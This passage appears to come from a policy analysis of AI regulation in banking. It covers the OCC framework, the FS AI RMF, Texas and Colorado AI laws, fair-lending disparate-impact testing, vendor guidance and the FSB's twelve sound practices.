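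The disagreement had sharpened by September. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that a group of state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The next day, in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure these systems operate safely. He accepted that federal guidance had stopped short of rules.

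The regulators' reason for waiting has some merit. SR 11-7 stayed in place for fifteen years, and changing a formal rule usually takes a year or more. If the agencies had written detailed rules for chatbots in 2023, banks would now be applying them to AI agents that move money.

But waiting also does harm, mostly to small banks. Without guidance from the agencies, each examiner has to decide what is good enough. Two banks using the same vendor's chatbot could receive opposite verdicts, and a bank with a dozen employees can't afford a law firm to predict which it will get. Harker may be right that examiners can manage with the tools they have, but a bank also needs to know what to prepare before the examiner arrives.

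The OCC's November framework is a reasonable compromise between these positions, because it sets out for banks what examiners may consider without making it a rule. It doesn't cover banks with other federal supervisors, but the Federal Reserve and the FDIC could issue something similar.

Regulators also have an easier option, which they have used before. In 2024 their joint council, the FFIEC, announced that it would retire its own cybersecurity assessment tool. It suggested several alternatives, including the CRI Profile, without endorsing any particular one. One such sentence about the FS AI RMF would create no duty, but a small bank would at least know that its examiner sees some value in its work on 193 objectives.

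### State laws that reward a recognised framework

Some states give a voluntary framework legal effect by offering a defence to firms that follow it. Under a 2018 Ohio law, for example, a firm has a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if it followed the NIST cybersecurity framework or one of several other standards.

Texas has a similar provision for AI in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI supplement or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for AI risk. Colorado's legislature put a comparable defence into its 2024 AI act but postponed the act before it took effect, so firms should check the current text before relying on it.

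A bank could reasonably argue that the FS AI RMF qualifies in Texas. CRI built it on NIST's framework, drew on the supplement that the Texas legislature named, and published the result with Treasury's support. However, the FS AI RMF is new, its publisher is an industry coalition, and no court seems to have considered whether it qualifies.

A bank at the Minimal adoption stage can meet all 126 of its objectives without addressing the framework's other 104. The state could argue that this is not substantial compliance, and the bank would reply that CRI never meant the other 104 to apply to it. The bank would need records showing that it chose the right stage.

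The defence matters more to nonbank lenders and banks' vendors than to banks, because Texas treats a federally insured bank as complying with the act's ban on discrimination if it complies with banking law.

America's Credit Unions' *AI framework calls on regulators to address sector-specific uses* (2026) reports that in March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, while leaving states free to enforce their general laws. The White House also wanted each regulator to handle AI in its own sector. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law. Until it does, a lender in several states must reconcile rules that differ from state to state, a problem the Cyber Risk Institute described to the FSB.

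### Fair lending

The FS AI RMF and federal policy have diverged on discrimination. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Roundup*, a bank that applies only NIST's general framework has significant gaps on fair lending. CRI's objectives on bias testing help to fill them, but federal regulators no longer look for much of what such tests detect.

The relevant legal idea is disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than another without a good business reason, even if the lender doesn't intend to discriminate. Suppose a credit model rejects 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 15% from another, although it had no data on ethnicity. Under a disparate-impact standard, the lender would have to justify the model, and could still lose if a fairer model served its purpose just as well.

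In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from Regulation B. The regulation may have changed since then, so a lender would need to check the current text.

The bias tests still have a legal purpose. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and a test may reveal it. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and neither the president nor a regulator can overrule that decision. States also have their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged among other things that it had failed to test its AI models for disparate impact. The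 settlement, reached seven months before the FS AI RMF was released, also required the company to set up AI governance and testing of the kind that CRI describes.

Testing also creates a legal risk, because the 30% and 15% in the example would be in the bank's records and a plaintiff could ask to see them. Regulation B protects some self-tests from disclosure, but only if they create information that the bank could not get from its loan and application files. An ordinary bias test compares decisions in those files, so the protection would not apply. A bank should involve its lawyers and decide what it will do about a gap before it runs the test, because a record of a gap that it found and ignored would be worse for it in court than no record.

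### Guidance on vendors

Almost everything the community bank knows about its chatbot comes from the vendor. The agencies' 2023 joint guidance on third-party relationships doesn't exclude any type of AI, and it covers planning, due diligence, contracts, monitoring and termination. The OCC still links to it from the web page that announces the November framework. The agencies have proposed new guidance on third-party risk that would matter to more small banks than any AI document, but the proposal doesn't replace the 2023 guidance.

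The objectives under GV-6 fit into that process as extra questions for AI vendors, but they don't oblige vendors to answer. Brendt Lauck of Eide Bailly told Independent Banker that the industry needs a third-party process to accredit AI agents. Neither February document creates such a process, which would let a hundred small banks rely on the same inspection instead of each sending the vendor a questionnaire.

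### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The FSB's set of twelve practices is the international equivalent of the FS AI RMF and is much shorter. The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026, after the consultation in which CRI took part. Four of the practices concern governance across the firm and correspond roughly to CRI's Govern function. The other eight cover a system's life cycle, from risk assessment and model choice to human oversight, cybersecurity and vendors.

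In its June draft, the FSB described its sound practices as a menu and said it did not intend to set an international standard. It also "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the practices will influence supervisors anyway, because they bring together what major regulators already expect. The law firm recommends that banks compare their own arrangements with the practices and keep a central AI inventory. A bank that has completed the six objectives under GV-1.6 already has that inventory.

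The FSB's practices are more closely linked to American supervision than their origin suggests. The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman chairs the FSB committee responsible for them, and GFMA (2026), a global alliance of capital-markets associations, addressed its comments to her. Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation. The practices are compatible with her call for lighter supervision because they are less demanding for small firms and minor uses.

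CRI had asked the FSB to cite the FS AI RMF beside the NIST framework in the appendix of the final report. It argued that firms could not carry out the third practice, on bringing AI into their existing risk management, without a way to turn principles into daily control objectives, which the FS AI RMF provides. This is a fair account of what the FSB's practices lack. Under the tenth practice, for example, human oversight should be in proportion to a system's risk and autonomy, but a bank would still have to work out who reviews its fraud scores and when.

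It is unclear whether the FSB agreed to the request. DIGIT reports that the FSB added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks after the consultation, but does not mention a reference to the FS AI RMF. A citation would have given the framework no legal force. It would mainly have helped banks that work in several countries. A bank with offices in New York and Singapore could have shown both supervisors the same spreadsheet and pointed to the FSB's appendix to explain what it was. The bank would still have had to sort its systems by risk separately for each supervisor because, as CRI warned the FSB, national regimes use different tiers.
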